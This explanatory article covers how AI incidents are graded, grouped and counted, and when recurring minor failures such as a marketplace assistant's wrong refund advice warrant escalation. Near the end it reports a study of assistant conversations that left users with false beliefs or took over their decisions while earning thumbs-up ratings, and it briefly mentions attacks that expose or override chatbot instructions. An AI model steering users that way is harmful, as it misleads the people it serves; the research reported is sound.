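# When a Recurring Minor AI Failure Should Be Escalated as Serious

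## How AI incidents are rated, and how a minor one can grow

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system contributes to harm. Companies, regulators and researchers record these incidents, much as aviation authorities record accidents, to find out what goes wrong and stop it from happening again. Many also grade each incident by how much harm it did, because nobody has time to investigate everything. A death gets a full inquiry, while a chatbot's wrong answer about a shop's opening hours is only logged.

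Grading of this sort works well for single events but less well when the same small failure keeps happening. A low grade is right when an assistant gives one customer bad advice. But if it gives the same bad advice to thousands of customers, each case may still deserve a low grade even though the total harm is large and growing. At some point somebody should escalate the failure, though it is difficult to know when. Escalating means passing the failure to people with more authority or to a regulator. Whoever escalates it may also need to reclassify it, which means changing its original grade.

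### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that it hopes countries will share. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a customer who loses $40 because a chatbot misstated a refund policy has suffered a very small AI incident under this definition.

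In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If the customer doubts the chatbot, checks the policy page and claims the refund in time, the event is a hazard.

*Adding structure to AI Harm* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, draws a similar line between "harm events", where harm happened, and "harm issues", where it nearly happened or reasonably could. Both are worth recording. Harm issues give developers a chance to fix a weakness before anyone suffers from it, while harm events provide evidence of how well existing safeguards work. It is not always clear whether something counts as harm. In one case CSET reviewed, a Scottish soccer club's AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of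 the ball. Some people would call this a harm, while others would call it a disappointment for the fans.

The definition of a serious AI incident has the same structure but requires more severe harm: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda put no number on "serious". They expect the threshold to depend on context and to differ between jurisdictions, as it does in the laws that set their own. They explain that the definition includes a "series of events" because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

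The OECD definition can therefore cover a minor failure that recurs, but it does not specify how many small incidents it takes, over what period, or how alike they have to be. The OECD's later reporting form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), does not settle this either. The form has 29 items. Seven are mandatory, including severity, which is rated from hazard to disaster. Optional items cover the date of the first known occurrence, the number of people affected and how widely the system is in use. No item records how often the failure has recurred. A reporter could add that under "additional information", but two reporters would be unlikely to do it in the same way.

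### How a severity scale works

A severity scale assigns a grade to a described harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies one to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The scale has 13 categories of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET's taxonomy of AI harm, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can receive grades in several categories, but the grades do not convert into each other. Mylius (2025), who developed the tool behind the tracker, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a given level of financial loss is as bad as the same level of privacy harm.

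What the levels mean in practice is easiest to see from the thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the CSET and Mylius scales for a survey of 272 AI experts. Two of their columns look like this:

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | under $10,000 | none to minor injuries |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
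| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5 Catastrophic | over $100 billion | more than 1 million deaths |

The thresholds are choices, and they leave a loss of $50 billion without a level. People who tested the survey thought the original threshold for Catastrophic was too low, so Saeri and colleagues raised it but did not change the level below. The width of the levels matters more for recurring failures. In the financial column, the upper limit of levels 2, 3 and 4 is a hundred times the lower limit, so a loss can grow from $10,000 to $900,000 and stay Minor.

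The grades are also somewhat noisy. A large language model assigns the tracker's grades after reading the reports of each incident. When Mylius spot-checked an earlier version, about 20% of incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human would give. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but human experts also disagree. A one-level difference between two similar incidents is therefore weak evidence that the underlying harm has changed.

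Most incidents fall near the bottom of such scales, where ratings are least informative. Under an earlier CSET scheme, preserved on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, with 16 unclear.

### Severity, risk and urgency

Suppose an online marketplace has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in one million conversations a week. About eight times a week, a customer reports that the assistant gave wrong refund advice, such as saying that a sale item can't be returned when it can. Each error costs the customer $40. The marketplace's staff review each report and rate it minor on their in-house scale. It would rank lower, as Negligible, on the scale in the table.

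Severity is the harm done by one event, here $40. Risk combines that harm with its probability, and Perset and Aranda describe it as a function of the two. The simplest such function multiplies them. The chance that any one conversation produces a reported error is 8 in 1,000,000, so the expected loss per conversation is about three hundredths of a cent. To get the expected loss for a whole week, one more number has to come in, the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred:

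weekly harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

For the marketplace that is 1,000,000 × 0.000008 × $40, or $320 a week.

Urgency, or how soon somebody has to act, is another separate matter. It depends on how the harm is likely to change and whether anyone can undo it later. If the refund errors doubled every week, the weekly loss would pass $10,000 after five doublings, and a sensible manager would drop other work to deal with them even though no single customer had lost more than $40. A failure that once cost a business partner $2 million, in a feature the marketplace has since switched off, is far more severe but can wait. People who use one grade for both severity and urgency will tend to leave the refund errors in the queue and rush to deal with the $2 million failure.

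### Four ways a minor failure can grow

**The failure rate rises.** A software update makes the assistant worse at reading the refund policy, and reported errors rise from 8 to 16 per million conversations. Customers now lose $640 a week in total. Each affected customer still loses $40, and a reviewer finds the same thing in the sixteenth report of the week as in the first.

**Exposure rises while the rate stays the same.** The marketplace opens in a second country and the assistant handles two million conversations a week. At 8 errors per million, that again makes 16 errors and $640. The result for customers is the same as after the bad update, but the company has a different problem. An engineer should look for what the update broke, whereas the expansion broke nothing. Even so, a failure rate that was acceptable in a small service may not be in a large one.

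The weekly count alone cannot distinguish these cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes the frequency of harm per use with the amount of use and people's readiness to report. A new "report this answer" button could also take the marketplace from 8 reports to 16 with no change in the assistant or its traffic. The paper proposes estimating the trends in exposure and in harm per use separately, then placing each problem in a grid. A problem is "Escalating" and needs urgent attention if harm per use is rising while exposure is steady or rising. It is "Mitigating" and needs close monitoring if exposure is rising while harm per use is steady or falling. When exposure is falling, the problem is "Concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "Receding" otherwise.

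The method would classify the bad update as Escalating and the expansion as Mitigating. The second label is too favorable, since twice as many customers are losing money and nobody has mitigated anything. A version of the method that allows for uncertainty treats a trend that moves by less than about 5% as flat, and any case with a flat trend as unclassifiable. If the figures are well measured, neither of the marketplace's doublings would then get a label, because each has one flat trend. The framework's separation of rate from exposure is more useful than its category names.

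A scheme that rates each event alone cannot reflect either kind of growth, because the rating depends only on harm per failure, not on exposure or failure rate. Suppose that the assistant's errors rose a thousandfold, to 8,000 a week. Customers would lose $320,000 a week, and more than $1 million within a month. A single event that caused a loss of that size would be rated Substantial, two levels above Negligible, but each of these errors would still be rated Negligible. MIT acknowledges that its own scale, which rates individual incidents, does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

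An incident's rating can also depend on how the errors are grouped into entries. Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. At the original rate of eight errors a week, the marketplace's customers lose about $16,600 in a year. On the scale in the table, the year's errors are a Minor incident if filed as one entry, but each is Negligible if they are filed as 416 separate entries.

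**Each failure does more harm.** The marketplace lets the assistant issue and refuse refunds itself. Before, a wrong answer was only advice, which the customer could check or an employee could correct. Now the same misreading of the policy issues a wrong refund or closes a claim that should have stayed open. A severity scale can in principle register this change, but in practice its levels are too wide, and errors that cost $40, $400 and $4,000 are all rated Negligible.

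**The failure reaches more vulnerable people.** The marketplace might start selling medical supplies, or become popular with customers on very low incomes. A $40 loss that is a nuisance to one person could be a week's groceries for another, but both count the same under a dollar threshold. Saeri and colleagues note more generally that severity depends on context, so a technical failure that matters little in one sector may be disastrous in another. A reviewer can take this into account only if the report records who was harmed. The OECD form has an item for affected groups, with options that include consumers, children and workers, but it would record a customer for whom $40 is a lot of money only as a "consumer".

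The effects of these changes multiply when they happen together, as they easily can when a product is doing well. If the failure rate doubles, the number of conversations doubles and the average loss goes from $40 to $400, the weekly harm becomes 40 times what it was, or $12,800, even though each error is still rated Negligible.

### Escalating too late and escalating too often

An escalation rule can be wrong in two directions. A rule that triggers too late lets harm accumulate. If the bad update doubles the marketplace's errors and nobody investigates for six months, about 200 extra customers lose money. Some will have missed the refund deadline, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to find the affected customers and repay them.

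A rule that fires too often takes up staff time and also makes staff less attentive, which is harder to measure. If every reported refund error triggers a two-hour review by a senior manager, eight reports a week take 16 hours. That is for a single small failure, and a large service will have many. Managers who have read fifty such alerts and found nothing new have good reason to skim the next one. If that alert is about the bad update, the company escalates too late despite all the earlier reviews.

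When a harm never stops, a trigger that is always on makes escalation meaningless, but having no trigger leaves the harm invisible, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026).

For a given set of data, a lower threshold for escalation means fewer late calls but more false alarms. The marketplace pays for false alarms at once, in salaries, while its customers pay for delays, $40 at a time, and many may never learn that the advice was wrong. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw the same mismatch across AI risks in general. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. A company that sets its own threshold and counts only its own costs will tend to set it too high.

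## Deciding when separate failures count as one recurring failure

Before the marketplace can tell whether its refund errors are becoming more common, someone has to decide which reports concern the same error. A recurring failure is a set of separate failures that people have judged to be the same problem, and different judgments lead to different counts. There is no agreed method for deciding this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether repeats of a failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments. Any rule based on patterns, such as the pattern-detection criterion of Gomez and colleagues, depends on the answers.

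### Why grouping comes before counting

Groups that are too narrow hide a trend. Suppose the marketplace's reviewers open a separate group for each product customers tried to return. The bad update raises the errors from 8 to 16 a week, but the marketplace sells thousands of products, so almost every group still holds a single report and none grows.

Grouping failures too broadly can create a false trend. Suppose the reviewers put every wrong answer into one group, and the marketplace then lets the assistant answer questions about deliveries. Twenty reports a week of wrong delivery dates would raise the group's weekly total from 8 to 28, even though the refund advice had not got worse.

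A similar distortion appears in public data. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two harms, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase in harms. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The researchers also used usage figures to estimate the number of such conversations in the US, which rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That is a 1.7-fold increase, compared with at least a 5,000-fold increase in the database's count of harms.

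Loose matching can also link unrelated failures through a chain of similar ones. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to work out which news reports described the same AI incident. At first, if report A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, and one group grew to more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which produced too many groups, 476 in a test on 351 known incidents. Refund errors could chain in the same way. A refused return resembles a missed return deadline, which resembles a late delivery, so a single group could grow to include errors that have little in common.

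### What two failures need to have in common

A grouping key is the feature that two failures must share to go into the same group. Visible behavior, such as refusing a return that should have been allowed, is the easiest key to apply because a reviewer can recognize it from the customer's report alone. But one behavior can have several causes, as it did when Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

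One way to group failures is by apparent root cause, meaning the cause that best explains a failure on the evidence so far. A single fix should end all the failures in such a group. EU finance and cybersecurity rules group repeated incidents this way. However, this method requires an investigation, and companies seldom investigate failures they have rated minor. They may therefore never find the shared cause that would have shown the failures to be more than minor.

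Grouping failures by model version is convenient if the company logs the version, and it helps engineers find a bad update. But if version is the only key, the count restarts with every release. If the marketplace updates its assistant weekly, a fault that lasts all year is split into 52 groups of about eight reports. A component, such as the search tool that fetches the refund policy, usually lasts longer than a version, so it is a better key for faults that persist across updates.

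A manager who wants to know the total loss might group failures by kind of harm. That would put wrong refund advice together with overcharging, which is fine for adding up money but doesn't help an engineer much in deciding what to repair. Grouping by affected people can reveal a change that the other groupings miss. For example, the marketplace might still get eight reports a week, but with five from customers writing in Spanish, up from one. Unless Spanish-language traffic has grown as much, the service has become much worse for those customers.

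Reviewers can group reports by several keys at once, but each added key makes the groups smaller. Requiring reports to share the same behavior, cause, version and affected group would again produce groups with one report each.

### Choosing a time window

Reviewers need one time limit for merging reports of a single event and another for counting repeats. The first limit can be too short for events that stay in the news. The OECD's public incident monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event may become separate incidents if they are published further apart. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage of one incident often continues for months or even years. The marketplace can merge reports more easily because it can use the order number to recognize a customer who complains twice about the same refund.

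Counts of repeated failures vary by chance over short windows and are slow to show changes over long ones. At eight reports a week, or about one a day, a day with three reports means very little. But if reports double to 16 a week for the last four weeks of a year, the yearly average rises only 8%, from 8 to 8.6. Calendar quarters can also split a burst that runs from late June into early July. A rolling window, such as the most recent four weeks, avoids that split. The marketplace could use a four-week window to catch sudden changes and a six-month window to catch slow ones.

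### Why AI failures are hard to match

Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, so the assistant may answer a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. An engineer who tries the customer's question once and gets the right answer has learned little. With an error rate of one in ten, the engineer would need to ask 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing the error at least once. The wording of the error may also differ each time, so matching errors by their text is unreliable.

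Many products often use the same model. Suppose a supplier sells one model to a hundred shops, and each shop sees two wrong refund answers a month. No shop has much reason to escalate, but the model produces 200 errors a month. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organization can see every sign of harm, because the evidence is spread across developers, cloud providers and the companies that use the model. Grouping all failures by model isn't always right, though, because each shop writes its own instructions for the assistant, and the errors might come from unrelated mistakes in those instructions.

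Updates change the system while reviewers are still counting its failures. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn researchers that a product can change substantially under the same brand name. Six months of errors by "the refund assistant" could therefore come from several different systems, and a supplier may have replaced the model even if the marketplace changed nothing. Recording the version with each report lets reviewers check later whether the errors came from different systems, without splitting the count now.

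Often nobody knows the cause when the report arrives. A customer can describe the wrong answer but can't tell whether the assistant misread the policy, fetched an old copy of it or lost the order date. To find out, an engineer needs logs of what the assistant retrieved and which instructions it had, and the company may not have kept them.

### How the AI Incident Database handles repeats

The editors of the AI Incident Database have had to decide when separate reports belong to one incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) imagine that a facial recognition system at checkpoints misidentifies many Palestinians and that someone reports every case. Writing a full entry for each would overwhelm the editors, while a single entry would lose the individual cases. They propose recording such cases as "variants", which are incidents with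 the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Each variant is listed under the original entry with its own number, so 100.3 would be variant 3 of incident 100. In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues added that variants would also make a useful dataset for safety testing, because they would provide many examples of inputs that led to harm.

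*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents to find which were hardest to record. Some had no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm's part began, and the harm continued after the accusations, since many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for every family.

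Cars of the same model can crash for different reasons, such as braking unexpectedly or misidentifying a stop sign, but reports often leave out the details needed to tell these failures apart. Other harms have no identifiable victims to count. In one recorded case, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say whether any one viewer was harmed, even if the effect on society was bad.

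Paeth and colleagues also concluded that some uncertainty is permanent. Companies lose logs, and even complete logs may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. One of the database's classification schemes therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Companies could sensibly do the same in their own reports, so that a reviewer can record a likely cause early without presenting it as settled.

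The database's current guide keeps the strict definition of a variant. If editors don't know which system was involved, or if the mechanism differs substantially, Atherton and McGregor advise linking the two incidents as related rather than as variants. They also allow separate entries for a campaign and one event within it when both are useful, provided editors link them and make the boundaries clear. These rules suit a public archive, where a false claim that two events share a cause could mislead readers for years. A company that required the same level of evidence before grouping its refund errors would group very few of them.

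### Sorting reports with language models

A large service may receive more reports than people can read, so language models increasingly sort them. In the classifier that Mylius built for the AI Incident Database, a model first summarizes an incident and assigns categories of risk and harm. In a second request, a model rates the severity using only structured information about the harm, because commentary in the original news reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

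Researchers usually judge such classifiers by whether they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 90% of reports but would have agreed on 80% by chance, their kappa is 0.5.

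Mengesha and colleagues asked a model and several people whether incidents matched a particular question. On both topics tested, the model agreed with people more, on average, than people agreed with each other. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The model did worse on the part of the vehicle task most like grouping failures by behavior, which was deciding whether the harmful event itself was of the right kind. Its kappa there was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. The test used only three or four human raters per topic and a single run of one model, so it supports no firm conclusion. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labeling how organizations responded to incidents. The model's labels had an overlap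 of 0.76 and 0.81 with those of the two annotators, whose overlap with each other was 0.66.

A model's sorting can agree with people's overall and still put many incidents in the wrong group. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, mostly of security risk, and compared samples with human judgments. The share of incidents that belonged in the category the models chose ranged from 13% in the worst categories to 93% in the best. The models did badly where definitions overlapped. They often confused attacks that expose a chatbot's hidden instructions with attacks that override them, and many real attacks do both. Four frontier models did no better than the baseline classifier, which suggests that vague categories are a bigger obstacle than weak models.

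Misfiled reports can create a false trend. Suppose the marketplace's classifier puts 5% of delivery complaints in the refund group. If delivery complaints rise from 100 to 300 a week, misfiled ones rise from 5 to 15, and the refund group grows from 13 to 23 with no change in refund errors. Replacing the classifier halfway through a count can have a similar effect. The marketplace should have people regularly check a sample from each group, and should re-sort old reports whenever it changes the classifier or the categories.

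### Ten refund reports, sorted twice

Here are ten invented reports from electronics customers, over four weeks with the same number of conversations each week. An engineer has checked the logs and noted an apparent root cause for each.

| Report | Week | What the assistant did | Apparent root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Refused a valid return | Misread the policy |
| 2 | 1 | Gave the wrong deadline | Fetched an old policy page |
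| 3 | 1 | Quoted the wrong return fee | Misread the policy |
| 4 | 2 | Refused a valid return | Misread the policy |
| 5 | 2 | Gave the wrong deadline | Lost the order date |
| 6 | 3 | Refused a valid return | Fetched an old policy page |
| 7 | 3 | Gave the wrong deadline | Fetched an old policy page |
| 8 | 3 | Quoted the wrong return fee | Fetched an old policy page |
| 9 | 4 | Refused a valid return | Misread the policy |
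| 10 | 4 | Gave the wrong deadline | Fetched an old policy page |

Counting them by behavior and then by cause gives this:

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| **By behavior** | | |
| Refused a valid return | 2 | 2 |
| Gave the wrong deadline | 2 | 2 |
| Quoted the wrong return fee | 1 | 1 |
| **By cause** | | |
| Fetched an old policy page | 1 | 4 |
| Misread the policy | 3 | 1 |
| Lost the order date | 1 | 0 |

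Errors from the old policy page rose from one to four, although the number of each kind of wrong answer stayed the same. The old page had a shorter deadline, a higher return fee and no returns on sale items, so a single fault produced all three kinds of wrong answer. The total stayed at five because the assistant misread the policy less often in the second half.

Five reports are too few to establish that errors from the old page became more frequent. If each error were equally likely to fall in either half, at least four of the five would fall in the second half about 19% of the time. The increase is still a good reason to check the search tool, because checking it takes an engineer only a few minutes.

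Sorting failures by cause can also hide a rise. If refused returns went from two to six and engineers attributed each of the six to a different fault, no cause would have more than one report. Customers would be losing three times as much money, but the increase would appear only in the count of failures by behavior.

The marketplace should therefore keep both groupings until it knows the cause. When a report arrives, reviewers can record the behavior and either add a "potential" cause or mark the cause as unknown. Sidhu and colleagues make a similar point about public databases, where schemes that classify causes and schemes that classify harms serve different purposes and can usefully coexist. Once engineers have confirmed a cause, for example by removing the old page and seeing those errors stop, they can group all the reports it explains and assess them together.

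Using two groupings counts each report twice, so the two sets of counts shouldn't be added together. More groups also mean more chances of a false alarm, and a company that would prefer not to escalate could choose whichever grouping shows no rise. The marketplace can prevent this selective choice by writing down its grouping keys and time windows before it looks at the counts, and by requiring a review when either grouping shows a clear increase.

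## Where failure counts come from and what they leave out

The marketplace's eight refund errors a week are only the ones that customers noticed and reported. Suppose that one affected customer in ten does so. The assistant is then making about 80 errors a week, and the count depends on three things:

recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures recorded

Here that is 1,000,000 × 0.00008 × 0.1, or 8. The share recorded differs greatly between sources and can change for reasons unrelated to the AI system.

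| Source | Who notices the failure | Exposure figure | Delay | What can raise the count if the system stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Journalists and people who submit reports | None | A day to several years | More press coverage, or editors researching a topic |
| Mandatory reports | The company, which must tell a regulator | Sometimes, such as miles driven | Depends on the law; ten days for self-driving collisions in California | More use, or a wider legal definition |
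| User complaints | Users who realize that something went wrong | The company has one but may not publish it | Until the user notices, which may be never | An easier complaint form, or news about the failure |
| Developers' logs | Software that searches conversations | The company has one | Short, once the software exists | A new classifier, or a different mix of users and topics |

### Public databases

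The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field. Nobody knows how much AI use lay behind either total, so the 55% increase is weak evidence of whether AI systems became more dangerous. Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), that the database's figures for past years keep changing, so these totals aren't final.

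The number of new entries also depends on what the editors decide to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton saw reports of faked videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. The search made the database more complete but its count less useful for spotting trends, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The 148 also include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

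The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find events in the news, and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Help Net Security reported in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* that the monthly count reached 435 at the start of the year. The monitor's figures are higher than the AI Incident Database's partly because it includes much more. Its entries for two days in November 2026 include Norway's limits on new data centers and a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests growing press interest in AI explains some of the rise in the count, although the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

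MIT's tracker reclassifies incidents from the AI Incident Database, so it is not a third count, and a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. The tracker adds severity levels, but these are hard to assign consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Researchers conventionally call that "fair", the second-lowest band above zero. A rise in the number of severe incidents could therefore come from a change of raters.

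### Checking a database against mandatory reports

California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage once a year. Companies that don't comply face penalties. These reports don't depend on press interest, and the mileage shows how much driving the collision count covers. But a car that runs a red light without hitting anything has no collision to report.

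Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the California data to test how much the AI Incident Database can reveal about changing risk. They borrowed their approach from epidemiology. Health agencies often have to act on case numbers that are late, incomplete and distorted by publicity, so they classify an outbreak by phase instead of waiting for exact figures. The researchers defined six phases for a type of AI incident:

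1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported one yet.
2. Rare occurrence: reports are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate is high and steady.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work well, and incidents are few and mild.

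A type of incident in the second phase might only need watching, while one in the third would call for an immediate investigation.

To infer the phase from reports, the researchers planned to correct the counts for delay, divide them by exposure and adjust for media attention. They would then classify each month by how high the result was and whether it was rising.

Correcting for delay matters because late reports make recent months look safer than they were. The AI Incident Database defines reporting lag, on its *Apps and Summaries* page, as the time from an incident to the first published report about it. In the study's data, the lag averaged 170 days for autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes (AI-generated fakes of real people), it averaged 17 days after 2021, and about half the incidents appeared in the press within a day. Editors then take more time to add the incident to the database.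 Abraham and colleagues estimated the missing reports from past delays, a method called nowcasting. If half of incidents usually take more than a month to surface, a count of 10 for last month becomes an estimate of 20. The correction also magnifies chance variation, because each extra report in this example adds two to the estimate. For deepfakes, the researchers multiplied the latest month's count by up to five.

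**Autonomous vehicles.** The database had 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The researchers compared it with the California data over 85 months. (They date this period from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, given how often each source assigned each phase. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore:

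κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Reporting delay did not explain the mismatch. The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, and shifting one by up to six months raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The robotaxi company Cruise shows how much the sources can differ. It suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the California data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database did not show that many of the cars had left the road. It recorded slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The difference was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of press coverage.

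The kappa of 0.062 probably makes the database look worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. The rules put such months in the first phase, and the California data were never in that phase, so those months could not match. The two sources agreed in a third of the other 39 months. The study also compared incidents from several places, some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, with collisions in California alone, so the two sources would disagree even if both counts were accurate.

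Mileage was available only from December 2020 to November 2024. In those four years the database had 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million autonomous miles driven in California. The raw count was flat while the rate per mile drifted down, and the researchers infer that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because a drift of that size would appear by chance about 27% of the time even if the rate had not changed, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

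Abraham and colleagues then tried to find the turning points by reading the database's reports. They excluded Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car, and they looked for companies starting or stopping work in California. This gave them Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They say this sequence identifies two of the most important shifts in the California data. The match is rough, since the shifts nearest to Cruise's arrival and exit came in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers also read the reports themselves, already knowing the industry's history, so a stricter test would use outside experts who had not seen the California data.

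The reading also relied on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. That may be reasonable for robotaxis, but for the marketplace it would rule out in advance the bad update that an escalation rule has to catch.

**Deepfakes.** No regulator counts deepfakes, and nobody knows how many are made. As a stand-in for exposure, the researchers counted the stars users had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and gave older stars less weight. They measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes found two across 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, one in July 2020 and one in March 2022. The researchers treated only the second as a change of phase. The adjusted level of risk then stayed higher for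 43 months, averaging 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

The researchers still found a rise to a higher level when they varied their assumptions, but its timing and classification changed. Depending on how quickly they discounted old stars, the change fell anywhere from September 2021 to February 2022. Under the six-phase rules, the later period was endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues call it unmitigated because they found no evidence that outside action had reduced the risk. When they divided the data more finely, the last eight months were classed as rare and mitigated, even though they had the most incidents, at 13.2 a month, because the tools had gained so many stars that the adjusted risk looked ordinary.

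Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident database statistics cannot determine the phase without people who know the technology and how it is used. In a conference abstract, they describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". The deepfake results support this better than the dates for Cruise do. The formulas gave conflicting answers, and somebody had to decide whether a high but level count meant the problem was under control. Experts who make such decisions should publish their reasons, because other people will repeat the conclusion. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* called the post a study in a headline.

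### What users do not report

The marketplace knows its own traffic, so it doesn't need a substitute such as GitHub stars. It knows much less about what share of errors customers report. A customer who believes the wrong answer keeps the unwanted item and never complains. A news story about the assistant might prompt a hundred customers to complain in one week about errors from the past year.

Some users give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might disempower people by leaving them with false beliefs, or by making moral judgments and personal decisions they would otherwise make themselves. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false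 beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and those users often expressed regret. A company that counted only thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss many users who had come to believe something false.

Feedback can also show a rise that is hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Conversations had shifted toward riskier topics, but the share also rose within those topics. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings.

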